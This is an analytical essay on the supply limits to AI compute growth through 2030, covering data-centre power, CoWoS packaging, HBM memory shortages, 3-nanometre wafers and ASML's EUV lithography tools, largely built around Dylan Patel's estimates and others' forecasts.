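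- **Fuel cells** turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Patel says that the main supplier, Bloom Energy, can expand production quickly, though its fuel cells cost somewhat more than a combined-cycle plant.
- **Solar panels or wind turbines with batteries** need no gas, but they need land and large batteries. Patel suggests planning on only about 15% of a wind turbine's maximum output.

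A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel thinks developers could pay as much as $3,500 for other equipment. With losses and spare capacity included, the difference comes to $3.2–3.5 billion per gigawatt of compute, or about 7% of its $50 billion total cost. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would also add little, raising the hourly cost of Nvidia's H100 chip from $1.40 to about $1.50.

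Developers accept inefficient engines because a delay would cost far more. A gigawatt of compute rents for $10–13 billion a year, so three or four months of rent would cover the extra cost of the generators. Not all of that rent is profit, but during a delay the owner also has to pay for idle chips that are losing value.

Flexible demand could let more data centres use the existing grid. Utilities build for the hottest days of the year, so part of their capacity is idle most of the time. Data centres could use this spare capacity if they agreed to run on batteries or reduce their work during the few peak hours. Patel estimates that enough batteries and backup plants could free about 20% of the American grid, or 200 gigawatts, although he concedes that the regulation would not be easy.

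*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study, gave a lower figure. It estimated that the grid could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity use, equal to about 22 hours at full power, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1%. The study did not model whether local power lines could carry the extra load, so some of this capacity may be in places where a data centre can't use it.

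### Patel's case that power will not be the limit

Patel argues that developers can switch between many sources of power, while chips have few suppliers and much more complicated supply chains. When asked about turbine blades with lead times beyond 2030, he said that there were many other ways to make electricity and that they could be inefficient. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, and he says data centres have ordered hundreds of gigawatts from them. He expects each of the main alternatives to supply tens of gigawatts.

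Patel's view implies that the elasticity of substitution is high for power and low for chips. The cost figures support him. Paying more than twice as much for generators raises the total cost of a site by only 7%, so price alone is unlikely to stop many projects.

The best evidence against Patel's view comes from idle chips. In November 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the company could end up with chips in inventory that it could not plug in, and that this was already a problem because it lacked finished buildings with power. By the test of idle inputs, Microsoft then had a surplus of chips, and powered buildings were its bottleneck. But this evidence comes from only one company, and Nadella's remark does not distinguish slow construction from a lack of electricity. Patel himself mentions late data centres at several companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

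Smaller aeroderivative turbines, an alternative to large ones, also have a growing queue. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative turbines and shipped 16, and took orders for 52 large turbines and shipped 13. Orders were about four times shipments for both kinds. One quarter is a short period, however, and other manufacturers may have had more spare capacity.

On-site power still requires other scarce inputs. Gas engines need a pipeline with spare capacity, an air permit and electricians to install them. The site also needs smaller transformers and switchgear, the heavy switches that control and protect its circuits. Wood Mackenzie put the wait for switchgear at 44 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. In an earlier survey, the wait for padmount transformers, which sit on the ground close to the user, was about 75 weeks, and it was still rising in 2025.

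Patel hopes to free 200 gigawatts on the grid, but developers could use that capacity only once. He thinks chipmakers could supply about 200 gigawatts of new AI compute a year by 2030. If the United States kept its share of more than 70%, it would have to power at least 140 gigawatts of new compute every year. Even if utilities freed all the spare capacity, it would last less than a year and a half at that rate, or little more than a year after allowing for cooling and losses.

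### Does power limit the total?

At the 2026 rate of about 20 gigawatts a year, power mainly determines where and when data centres open. Developers can pay for on-site generation, move to Texas or buy a place in someone else's turbine queue. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110–120 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, of which 70–80 would be needed even without data centres. The other 30–50 gigawatts of turbines could power roughly 17–31 gigawatts of compute, which is close to what the United States alone was adding in 2026.

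These delays still reduce the total compute available at any given date. If every American site opened six months late, the country would have 10 gigawatts less compute at the end of 2026 than developers had planned. As long as the delay stayed at six months, it would not limit how much compute was eventually built.

A cap becomes more likely if yearly additions grow several times larger. If "hundreds of gigawatts" of on-site equipment means 200–300 gigawatts, and American data centres receive all of it between 2027 and 2030, they would get an average of 50–75 gigawatts a year, enough for about 30–45 gigawatts of compute. If the grid powered the same amount of compute, as Patel's even split implies, the United States could add about 60–90 gigawatts of compute a year. This rough estimate is three to four times the 2026 rate but well below 140 gigawatts. Deliveries in 2030 would probably be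 above the average because manufacturers are still expanding.

Power is therefore unlikely to cap American AI compute before about 2028, but Patel's confidence is harder to justify for 2030. By his own figures, there would be enough power for a large expansion, but less than is needed for the one he thinks chipmakers could supply. The gap could close if engine makers expand faster than turbine makers have, or if regulators let data centres use the grid's idle capacity. Developers could also build more data centres abroad, in countries such as Malaysia, India and Australia. That would limit the amount of compute in America, but not necessarily the world total.

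## Chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory, 2023–2026

CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited the supply of AI chips more than any other inputs between 2023 and 2025. Chip designers have fewer alternatives to them than data-centre developers have to gas turbines, which can be replaced with engines or fuel cells. According to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, TSMC does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and three companies make essentially all of the HBM. Those three are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

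The packaging shortage eased in the spring of 2025. Memory then became the bottleneck, and its makers expect the shortage to last for years.

### How CoWoS joins a processor to its memory

An AI processor needs data so quickly that its memory has to sit right beside it, connected by thousands of very fine wires. An ordinary circuit board can't carry wires that fine. In its CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process, TSMC makes an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. It mounts the processor and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on the interposer, then attaches the assembly to a base that connects it to the circuit board.

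Phones and most computers don't need this kind of packaging, so TSMC had little capacity for it when demand for AI chips rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. AI companies could outbid phone makers for processor wafers, but outbidding other industries couldn't free up much CoWoS capacity because almost all of it already went to AI chips.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
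|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–140,000 (forecasts) |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 (reported plan) |
| 2028 | 260,000 (reported plan) |

TSMC doesn't publish these figures, so they all come from analysts and suppliers. The figures up to 2025 and the low end of the 2026 range are from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Later estimates for 2026 are higher. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which is also the source of the 2028 figure, gives 130,000, and TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the bank Mizuho raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000. The 2027 figure is market talk reported in Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

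### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's CoWoS and HBM went into chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Their share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Last quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The CoWoS share fell to 83% in the second quarter of 2025 and stayed near that level. The bottleneck moved from packaging to memory during the year, judging by which inputs sat idle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

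The rise in the four designers' share of the HBM market in early 2025 is weaker evidence of a shortage than its size suggests. Chinese companies had stockpiled HBM before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million stacks that month. When they stopped buying, the world market shrank from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion a quarter. As a result, the four designers' share rose by 21 percentage points, although their purchases grew by only about 15%. Their 97% share at the end of the year is stronger evidence, because the market had grown to $11.2 billion by then.

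Export rules also made the packaging shortage slightly worse. Nvidia had made 600,000–700,000 H20 chips for China that it could not sell after the United States restricted them in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that most of these chips went through packaging between December 2024 and February 2025, when CoWoS was scarcest.

### Why packaging capacity grew so quickly

TSMC increased its CoWoS capacity about 2.6-fold in 2024 and almost doubled it in 2025. Packaging uses simpler equipment than chipmaking. An interposer carries mainly wiring, with lines much coarser than those of a modern processor, so TSMC can make it with older tools. In July 2026, packaging equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive, even though the whole industry was expanding. A new memory factory takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*.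 TSMC could hardly have more than doubled its packaging capacity in one year if each expansion had required a factory like that.

Other companies could also take some of the work. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) names the packaging firms ASE and Amkor, and reports that Nvidia used Amkor for H200 chips meant for China. Intel's competing method, EMIB, connects chips through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. Amazon and Google have begun to use it.

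Packaging capacity became tight again in 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). He was answering a question about competition from Intel, so he had a reason to stress demand. But *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) also found CoWoS capacity in short supply in September, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* suggests that TSMC thought customers would pay more.

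In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described the CoWoS shortage as easing. They said TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match its supply of processor wafers, since extra packaging lines would have nothing to package. Packaging and wafers can therefore run short at about the same time, so it is hard to say whether packaging was a separate bottleneck in 2026. If it was, TSMC can probably fix it sooner than a shortage of wafers or memory.

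### How HBM is made

Manufacturers make HBM from separate DRAM chips. They cut tiny holes through each chip and fill them with metal so that signals can travel vertically through the silicon. They then thin the chips, stack eight, twelve or more of them on a base chip, and bond them together. The base chip passes data between the stack and the processor.

A gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues. This is partly because the vertical connections and the extra circuits for moving data quickly take up area that could otherwise hold memory. The maker also loses more of its output, because one bad chip or bond can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of being good, 85% of eight-layer stacks will work but only 78% of twelve-layer ones. If a type of memory needed twice the area per gigabyte and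 a third of the output was lost in stacking and testing, it would use three times as many wafers per usable gigabyte.

The ratio is getting worse. Chiam and colleagues expected it to approach four with HBM4, introduced in 2026, and to rise further with HBM4E in 2027. Nvidia wanted HBM4 to run at speeds that the makers, especially Micron, had trouble reaching with acceptable yields. According to Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*, Samsung said in October 2026 that HBM4E and HBM5 would need larger chips and more layers of metal wiring.

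### More memory in every chip

The four designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and HBM accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates in billions of dollars.

| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 | 19.4 |
| CoWoS packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| Processor wafers | 3.1 | 7.0 | 3.9 |
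| Other parts | 2.8 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 | 30.1 |

At these proportions, a 20% increase in the price of CoWoS would raise component costs by about 3%, while the same increase for HBM would raise them by 12%.

Nvidia's HBM purchases nearly tripled as it sold more chips and each new model carried more memory. Its share of world supply rose from 46% to 69%. Suppose memory makers can supply 288 million gigabytes of HBM in a year, with no losses in packaging.

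| Nvidia chip | HBM per chip (GB) | Chips the supply allows |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 3.6 million |
| H200 | 141 | 2.0 million |
| B200 | 192 | 1.5 million |
| B300 | 288 | 1.0 million |

If the memory makers doubled their output while Nvidia moved from the H100 to the B300, Nvidia could still make only 2 million chips, 44% fewer than before. The newer chips are faster, however, so the drop in chip count overstates the loss of computing power. If a B300 did 2.5 times the work of an H100, switching to it with a fixed memory supply would reduce the number of chips by 72% but computing power by only about 30%. Much of the extra memory is also useful, since it lets a chip hold larger models and serve more users at once.

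Chiam and colleagues expect a later chip, Rubin Ultra, to carry roughly four times as much HBM as Rubin, which has about as much as the B300. The supply in the example would then be enough for only about 250,000 chips.

### Record prices, but little more output

Global DRAM revenue, including HBM, reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 369% more than a year earlier, but shipments had risen by only about 4%, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price per gigabyte must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier.

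DRAM contract prices were still rising at the end of the year, though more slowly. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives increases of about 80% in the second quarter, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth. The third-quarter figure may be too high for the market as a whole, because Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that DRAM industry revenue grew by only 24.5% that quarter. Either shipments fell or many customers paid less than the quoted prices.

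The shortage has been very profitable for memory makers. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung's memory revenue was a record 140.7 trillion won. The company had already sold all the HBM it expected to make in 2027, and customers were asking for more.

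SK Hynix planned to invest at least 40 trillion won in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. That is less than half of its operating profit for a single quarter, and the company also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from one-off investment gains. Like the polysilicon makers in 2004, memory companies remember earlier gluts. They also lack finished cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that chip equipment needs, so more money would not have produced much more memory in 2026.

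The new factories will not ease the memory shortage soon. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* forecasts no relief from SK Hynix's new plants in South Korea and the United States until at least late 2027. Micron's new plants should open in 2027 or 2028, according to Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage*. Samsung planned to spend 76.8 trillion won in 2026 on its chip business, which includes processor factories as well as memory. It told investors that higher spending in 2027 would do little to raise output in 2028 because of the time needed to build a plant, install equipment and start production.

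High memory prices also reduce what AI companies can spend on everything else. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the big cloud companies would increase their capital spending by 50% in 2027 and the share of it going to DRAM and flash storage would rise from 47% to 68%. If both forecasts were right, the companies would spend about 9% less on everything other than memory. Price growth has slowed since August, so the forecast may be too pessimistic.

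### Why HBM competes with ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary DRAM come from the same kind of wafer, so a memory maker can produce more of one by making less of the other. For years HBM earned higher margins, and makers shifted wafers towards it. This helped create the shortage of ordinary DRAM, which then rose in price until it was at least as profitable as HBM.

Based on the demand estimates of Chiam and colleagues, HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits sold in 2026. If each bit of HBM takes three times the wafer capacity of ordinary DRAM, HBM would occupy about 22% of DRAM wafers. Manufacturers could double HBM output without using more wafers in total, but ordinary DRAM production would fall by almost 30%.

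AI servers need ordinary memory as well as HBM. Nvidia's Vera, the general-purpose processor that works alongside Rubin chips, comes with 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary memory, three times as much as its predecessor. Cloud companies also need ordinary memory for the servers that are replacing their ageing ones. If memory makers moved too many wafers to HBM, customers could have AI chips but too little ordinary memory for the servers that hold them.

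The makers also had little financial reason to switch in 2026. Customers had agreed HBM prices in advance, while ordinary DRAM prices kept climbing. If a gigabit of HBM takes three times the wafer capacity, it has to sell for three times as much to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and more to cover the cost of stacking. The demand estimates imply sales of about 99 billion gigabits of DRAM a quarter, so revenue of $193 billion is about $1.95 a gigabit. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a range of $3 to $5.50 a gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, which is 1.5 to 2.8 times that figure.

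This comparison is rough because it combines a yearly demand estimate from March with one quarter's revenue. But it suggests that HBM would earn less per wafer than ordinary memory, even at the top of that range. Makers may still prefer HBM because its buyers commit to large orders a year ahead, and the price of ordinary memory could fall before then.

### Contracts, diverted memory and leaner models

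According to Epoch AI, major customers reportedly offered to finance new production lines at SK Hynix and the EUV lithography tools for them. As when solar companies prepaid for polysilicon, the money can't increase output until the new factories are ready.

Long-term contracts have spread quickly. SK Hynix has signed agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung has signed with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten more. It wants such contracts to cover 60–70% of its capacity in 2030. Price caps in these agreements already apply to almost half of all DRAM purchases, which helps explain why average prices are rising more slowly.

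Buyers without long-term contracts compete for the rest. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that in October 2026 industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two or three quarters. Total output is unlikely to fall that far, since the makers are expanding and Yicai reports that shipments are still growing. The estimate probably refers to the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts.

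Phone and computer makers have been the main losers. As memory became more expensive, they raised their prices, and Chiam and colleagues expected shipments of consumer devices to fall by 10–15% in 2026. A 10% fall would free about 11 billion gigabits of memory, or 3% of DRAM demand. That equals almost a third of HBM demand, but the same wafers would produce only a third as many gigabits of HBM. This would raise HBM supply by about 11%, enough for roughly 1.6 million chips with 288 gigabytes each. Memory makers had probably already planned for a fall of this size, so it would not provide extra supply.

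AI developers can also design models that need less memory. When a language model writes a reply, it keeps a record of the earlier text, called a key-value cache, and reads it again for every new word or part of a word. The cache grows with the length of the text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate its size in bytes as

2 × L × h × d × n × 2

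Here L is the number of layers, h the number of separate sets of keys and values in each layer, d the size of each key or value, and n the length of the text in tokens (words or parts of words). The first 2 counts keys and values separately, and the last is the number of bytes per value. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache of the small model Llama 2 7B would take 69 gigabytes, five times as much as the model itself. Llama 3 8B is slightly larger but shares each set of keys and values among several parts of the model, which cuts h from 32 to 8 and the cache to 17 gigabytes. The Chinese company DeepSeek instead compresses the keys and values, which reduces the cache about tenfold from the original method.

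Developers can also store the model's parameters less precisely. Storing 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each instead of the usual 16 reduces the memory they take from 140 gigabytes to 35, so the model would fit on one H100 instead of two, with room left for the cache.

These savings are large, but developers were using many of them before the shortage began, so current demand already reflects them. Companies may also use the memory they save for longer texts or more users. Another common design, mixture of experts, increases memory use. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves computation, but all of them have to stay in memory.

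### When the shortage could end

| Source | Expected course | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | HBM short through 2027 | All three makers effectively sold out |
| CSIS | No relief until at least late 2027 | Opening dates of SK Hynix's plants |
| Kwon, citing Samsung | Shortage continues in 2028 | Building times, larger HBM chips and market forecasts |
| Ganglani, citing SK Hynix | Could last through 2030 | The company's own outlook |
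| EconoTimes, citing Counterpoint | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 | Price forecast |

Counterpoint's forecast of stable prices is compatible with the others, because prices could stabilize while memory remained scarce. The consultancy Gartner also expects new factories to make little difference before 2028 and DRAM supply to stay tight through 2030, according to *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026). SK Hynix's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year of the memory shortage, according to *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026).

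The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 depend mostly on construction times, which are fairly predictable. A factory approved in 2027 can't add much supply before 2029. Forecasts for 2030 depend far more on demand. SK Hynix has an incentive to predict a long shortage, because it benefits when customers hurry to sign long contracts, but Gartner, which doesn't sell memory, predicts one just as long.

Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors' worries that new factories will bring back oversupply, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also raises the risk of overcapacity. The HBM shortage could end before those factories open if demand weakens. SK Hynix's shares lost just over half their value between the middle of 2026 and late October. Investors feared that AI companies would cut spending, partly because of delays in building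 data centres. If those delays got worse, companies would have nowhere to install new chips and would order less memory.

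## Advanced wafers and lithography tools, 2026 to 2030

Advanced wafers, like memory, ran short in 2026. Most new AI processors are made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Chiam and colleagues described the supply of its wafers as one of the biggest limits on AI compute, if not the biggest. The name "3-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, not the size of any part of the chip.

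TSMC prints the finest layers of these wafers with EUV lithography tools, which only ASML makes. Patel expects the tools to become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. In March 2026 he estimated that the tools in use in 2030 could make at most about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Four months later, ASML announced plans to expand faster than he had allowed for.

### Several chip families on one process

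TSMC began selling 3-nanometre wafers in 2023, mainly for phones and personal computers, while most AI chips still used older processes. In 2026 Nvidia began moving from Blackwell, a 4-nanometre design, to the 3-nanometre Rubin. Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 also use the 3-nanometre process, which AMD had adopted a generation earlier. Nvidia's Vera processor and newest networking chips need the same wafers.

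Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, even though TSMC is adding capacity. TSMC had no spare lines to meet the surge in AI demand because it had been slow to invest. The AI buildout began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

Companies that ordered early got most of the wafers. Patel says Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders well before Google or Amazon did. When Google later asked for more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5–10% extra for 2026. He also says TSMC was not raising prices, although memory makers were. TSMC rationed wafers by choosing between customers, so its prices are a poor measure of how severe the shortage was.

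### Taking wafers from phones

Phone makers were the obvious source of extra wafers, because expensive memory was already reducing phone sales. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phones account for 437,000 of the 3-nanometre wafers that TSMC starts in 2026, and calculate what AI companies could make with some of those wafers.

| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin chips | or extra TPU v7 chips |
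|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million |

At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, the larger shift would supply enough wafers for about two gigawatts of Rubin chips, a tenth of what he expected the United States to add in 2026. That shift is an extreme case, since Chiam and colleagues saw signs of a drop of only slightly more than 10% in phone demand.

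The extra processors would also need memory and packaging. Chiam and colleagues expected that customers who obtained more wafers would soon need more HBM, so extra wafers alone would probably have raised output only a little.

AI companies can't get many more wafers by displacing phone chips after 2027. If they already have 86% of 3-nanometre output, taking the rest would increase their supply by only 16%. AI chips will then move to the 2-nanometre process, where they will again compete with phone chips for wafers. Samsung and Intel could take some of the orders, and Samsung has already won work on Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips. But once AI companies have most of the advanced wafers, their supply can grow only about as fast as total factory output.

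### Clean rooms and the Arizona plants

TSMC could not install more machines in 2026 because it had run out of finished clean rooms. Chiam and colleagues expected this shortage to keep supply below demand for the next two years. Meanwhile, TSMC was running its 3-nanometre lines above their rated capacity and moving some production steps to other factories.

A new chip factory takes two to three years, partly because the building needs clean rooms, a floor that barely vibrates, and pipes for very pure water and dangerous gases. Technicians can install the production equipment only once the building is ready. Spending that began to rise in 2025 would therefore add few wafers before 2027 or 2028.

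TSMC's first plant in Arizona shows how labour and permits can delay a new chip factory. The company began building it near Phoenix in 2021 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed the start to 2025 because too few local workers had experience installing equipment in a chip factory. TSMC brought in technicians from Taiwan. Local building unions objected, and the two sides reached an agreement that December.

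The plant began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction started. The labour shortage therefore delayed the plant less than Liu had feared. In January 2025, C.C. Wei, who had succeeded Liu as chairman, said that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, partly because every step needed a permit. If he was right, a similar plant in Taiwan would have taken less than two years.

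Some of these difficulties should ease. In October 2024 Congress exempted many subsidised chip plants from federal environmental review, and later buildings on the Phoenix site can use workers who gained experience on the first. However, chip factories and data centres need some of the same electricians and pipefitters, so the AI boom has made those workers harder to hire.

### How an EUV tool prints a layer

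A chip has dozens of patterned layers. To make each layer, a fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography tool then projects the layer's pattern onto the wafer from a mask, which works like a stencil. Other machines add or remove material according to the pattern.

A 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 of these exposures, according to Patel, and about 20 of them use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The others use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) tools, whose longer wavelengths print coarser patterns.

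EUV light is difficult to produce. The light source, which ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes in San Diego, drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread and shape the tin, and the third heats it until it gives off EUV light.

Glass absorbs this light, so the tool has to direct it with mirrors. The German company Zeiss makes them by depositing many extremely thin layers on a precisely curved surface. A small fault in the coating or the curve can spoil the pattern. Patel says each tool has about 18 mirrors.

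The mask and the wafer sit on platforms called stages, which move in opposite directions while the light scans an area of 26 by 33 millimetres. The wafer then moves so the tool can expose the next area. Patel puts the stages' acceleration at about nine times that of gravity. Successive layers have to line up to within about three nanometres, so each moving part usually needs to be accurate to less than one nanometre.

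### Why ASML can't quickly build many more

Each of these parts has its own long supply chain. Zeiss has to make roughly 1,100 mirrors a year for 60 tools, and would have to make almost 2,000 for 110. Patel thinks fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and he says nobody can train more quickly. Machine tool builders had a similar problem in 1940, but their products were far simpler.

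ASML assembles and tests each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it. This takes many months. Patel says more than ten thousand suppliers contribute to the tool, directly or through other companies.

Customers could afford to pay much more for EUV tools, but it is difficult to turn that money into more tools. Each tool costs $300–400 million, so the three or four needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips a year cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the gigawatt itself. Doubling the price of the tools would add only 2–3% to the cost of the first gigawatt, and the same tools would keep making chips for years.

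Until recently, ASML and its suppliers also had little reason to try. Patel says that ASML has never raised its prices by more than its tools have improved, and that most companies in the supply chain did not believe forecasts of AI demand. Each supplier planned for somewhat less than its customer wanted, so plans became more cautious with each step up the chain. Zeiss, for example, considered going from 60 to 100 tools a year a large expansion, while Patel thought the industry needed a couple of hundred.

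### How Patel reached 200 gigawatts

Patel's estimate starts with the wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin chips and works back to the tools.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EUV exposures for 3-nanometre wafers | 55,000 wafers × 20 | 1.1 million |
| EUV exposures for 5-nanometre and memory wafers | remainder of Patel's total | about 0.9 million |
| Exposures per gigawatt | 1.1 million + 0.9 million | about 2 million |
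| Exposures per tool per year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% | about 590,000 |
| Tools per gigawatt per year | 2 million ÷ 590,000 | 3.4, rounded to 3.5 |
| Gigawatts per year in 2030 | 700 tools ÷ 3.5 | 200 |

Patel's 700 tools are a stock, made up of the 250–300 that chipmakers already own plus deliveries from 2026 to 2030. He puts deliveries at 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising gradually to 100 in 2030. With 275 tools at the start and steady growth in deliveries after 2027, the total is about 705.

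This calculation treats a tool delivered in December 2030 as if it had run all year. Counting only tools delivered by the end of 2029, which allows some time for installation, lowers the ceiling to about 170 gigawatts.

Patel compares the estimate with OpenAI head Sam Altman's goal of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030. That would take about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts, so Patel considers it feasible for one company, but five companies could not do it at once.

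### AI's share of the tools

Patel says that AI will not get every EUV tool, because phones and computers also need advanced chips. The share of tools assumed to go to AI affects the result more than the total number of tools does.

If the United States adds 20 gigawatts in 2026 and that is about 70% of the world total, the world adds roughly 28 gigawatts. The roughly 300 EUV tools in use could make about 86 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year if they made nothing else. AI is therefore using about a third of their capacity, or somewhat less, because many of the chips installed in 2026 are older designs that need fewer EUV exposures.

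Going from 28 gigawatts a year to 200 is a sevenfold increase. Growth in the number of tools, from about 300 to 700, would provide a factor of 2.3, and giving AI all of the capacity instead of a third would provide the remaining factor of three. Once AI has most of the tools, the second source of growth disappears, much as it does with phone wafers after 2027.

If AI had two-thirds of the tools in 2030, the ceiling would be about 133 gigawatts a year. An American share of 70% would then be about 93 gigawatts, slightly more than the 60–90 gigawatts that American power equipment might support. Chips and power could therefore start to limit the buildout at about the same time.

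### Faster tools and different chips

Patel used a fixed speed of 75 wafers an hour for simplicity, although he expects the tools to improve. ASML rates the older NXE:3600D at 160 wafers an hour and its successor, the NXE:3800E, at 220. Those ratings are based on less light per exposure than many production layers need, so real speeds are lower, but 75 still leaves plenty of room for improvement. An average of 100 wafers an hour would raise the ceiling by a third, to about 270 gigawatts.

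ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says in Benzinga's transcript *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that delivering 30% more tools in 2027 will add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries, because the newer models are faster. That is about 12% more capacity per tool. Chipmakers can also upgrade the tools they have. Patel expects light-source power to rise from 500 watts to 1,000, which would shorten each exposure, although the stages would still need time to move.

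The number of exposures per gigawatt could change in either direction. Patel's total implies about five EUV exposures per memory wafer, and that figure is rising as memory makers replace several DUV exposures with a single EUV one. At seven exposures per memory wafer, a gigawatt would need about four tools, and the ceiling would fall to roughly 175 gigawatts. If newer chips needed twice as much memory per gigawatt, the ceiling would fall to about 150 gigawatts.

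Chipmakers can also use fewer exposures. The second version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process has far fewer EUV layers than the first, which made it cheaper. High-NA tools, newer EUV machines with optics that print finer lines, could replace several ordinary exposures with one. ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel was using them for some layers of a PC processor. But ASML sold only one High-NA tool in the second quarter of 2026, so they may not change the total much before 2030.

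Gigawatts are also an awkward unit for a limit on chips because they measure electricity, not computing. If designers made each wafer's worth of chips draw 20% more power, the same tools' annual output would rise from 200 gigawatts to 240 with no increase in the number of chips. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, the world's computing power could grow quickly even if the gigawatts added each year stayed level. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its chips every two years. Part of that gain comes from using more silicon per chip, so the improvement per wafer is smaller.

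### Older processes and Chinese tools

Chipmakers could get around the EUV limit by making AI chips on the 7-nanometre process, which can work with DUV tools alone. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit calculations a second and the newer B100 a little over 1,000 trillion. That threefold gap might be acceptable to buyers who could not otherwise get a chip.

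Dylan Patel agrees that this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but expects older processes to play only a small part. A large model runs on many chips, and data moves more than ten times as fast within a chip as between chips. Older processes fit less computing on each chip, so the model spends more time on communication. He says Blackwell has about 20 times the performance of the earlier Hopper chips when running some Chinese models at a given speed per user, far more than the difference in raw calculation speed suggests.

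However, he notes that Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of process. The difference between them must therefore come mostly from chip design, number formats and networking, and a new 7-nanometre chip could include some of those improvements. Older processes are probably a better fallback than the A100's performance would indicate, though their chips would use more electricity for the same work and would still need HBM from the same limited supply.

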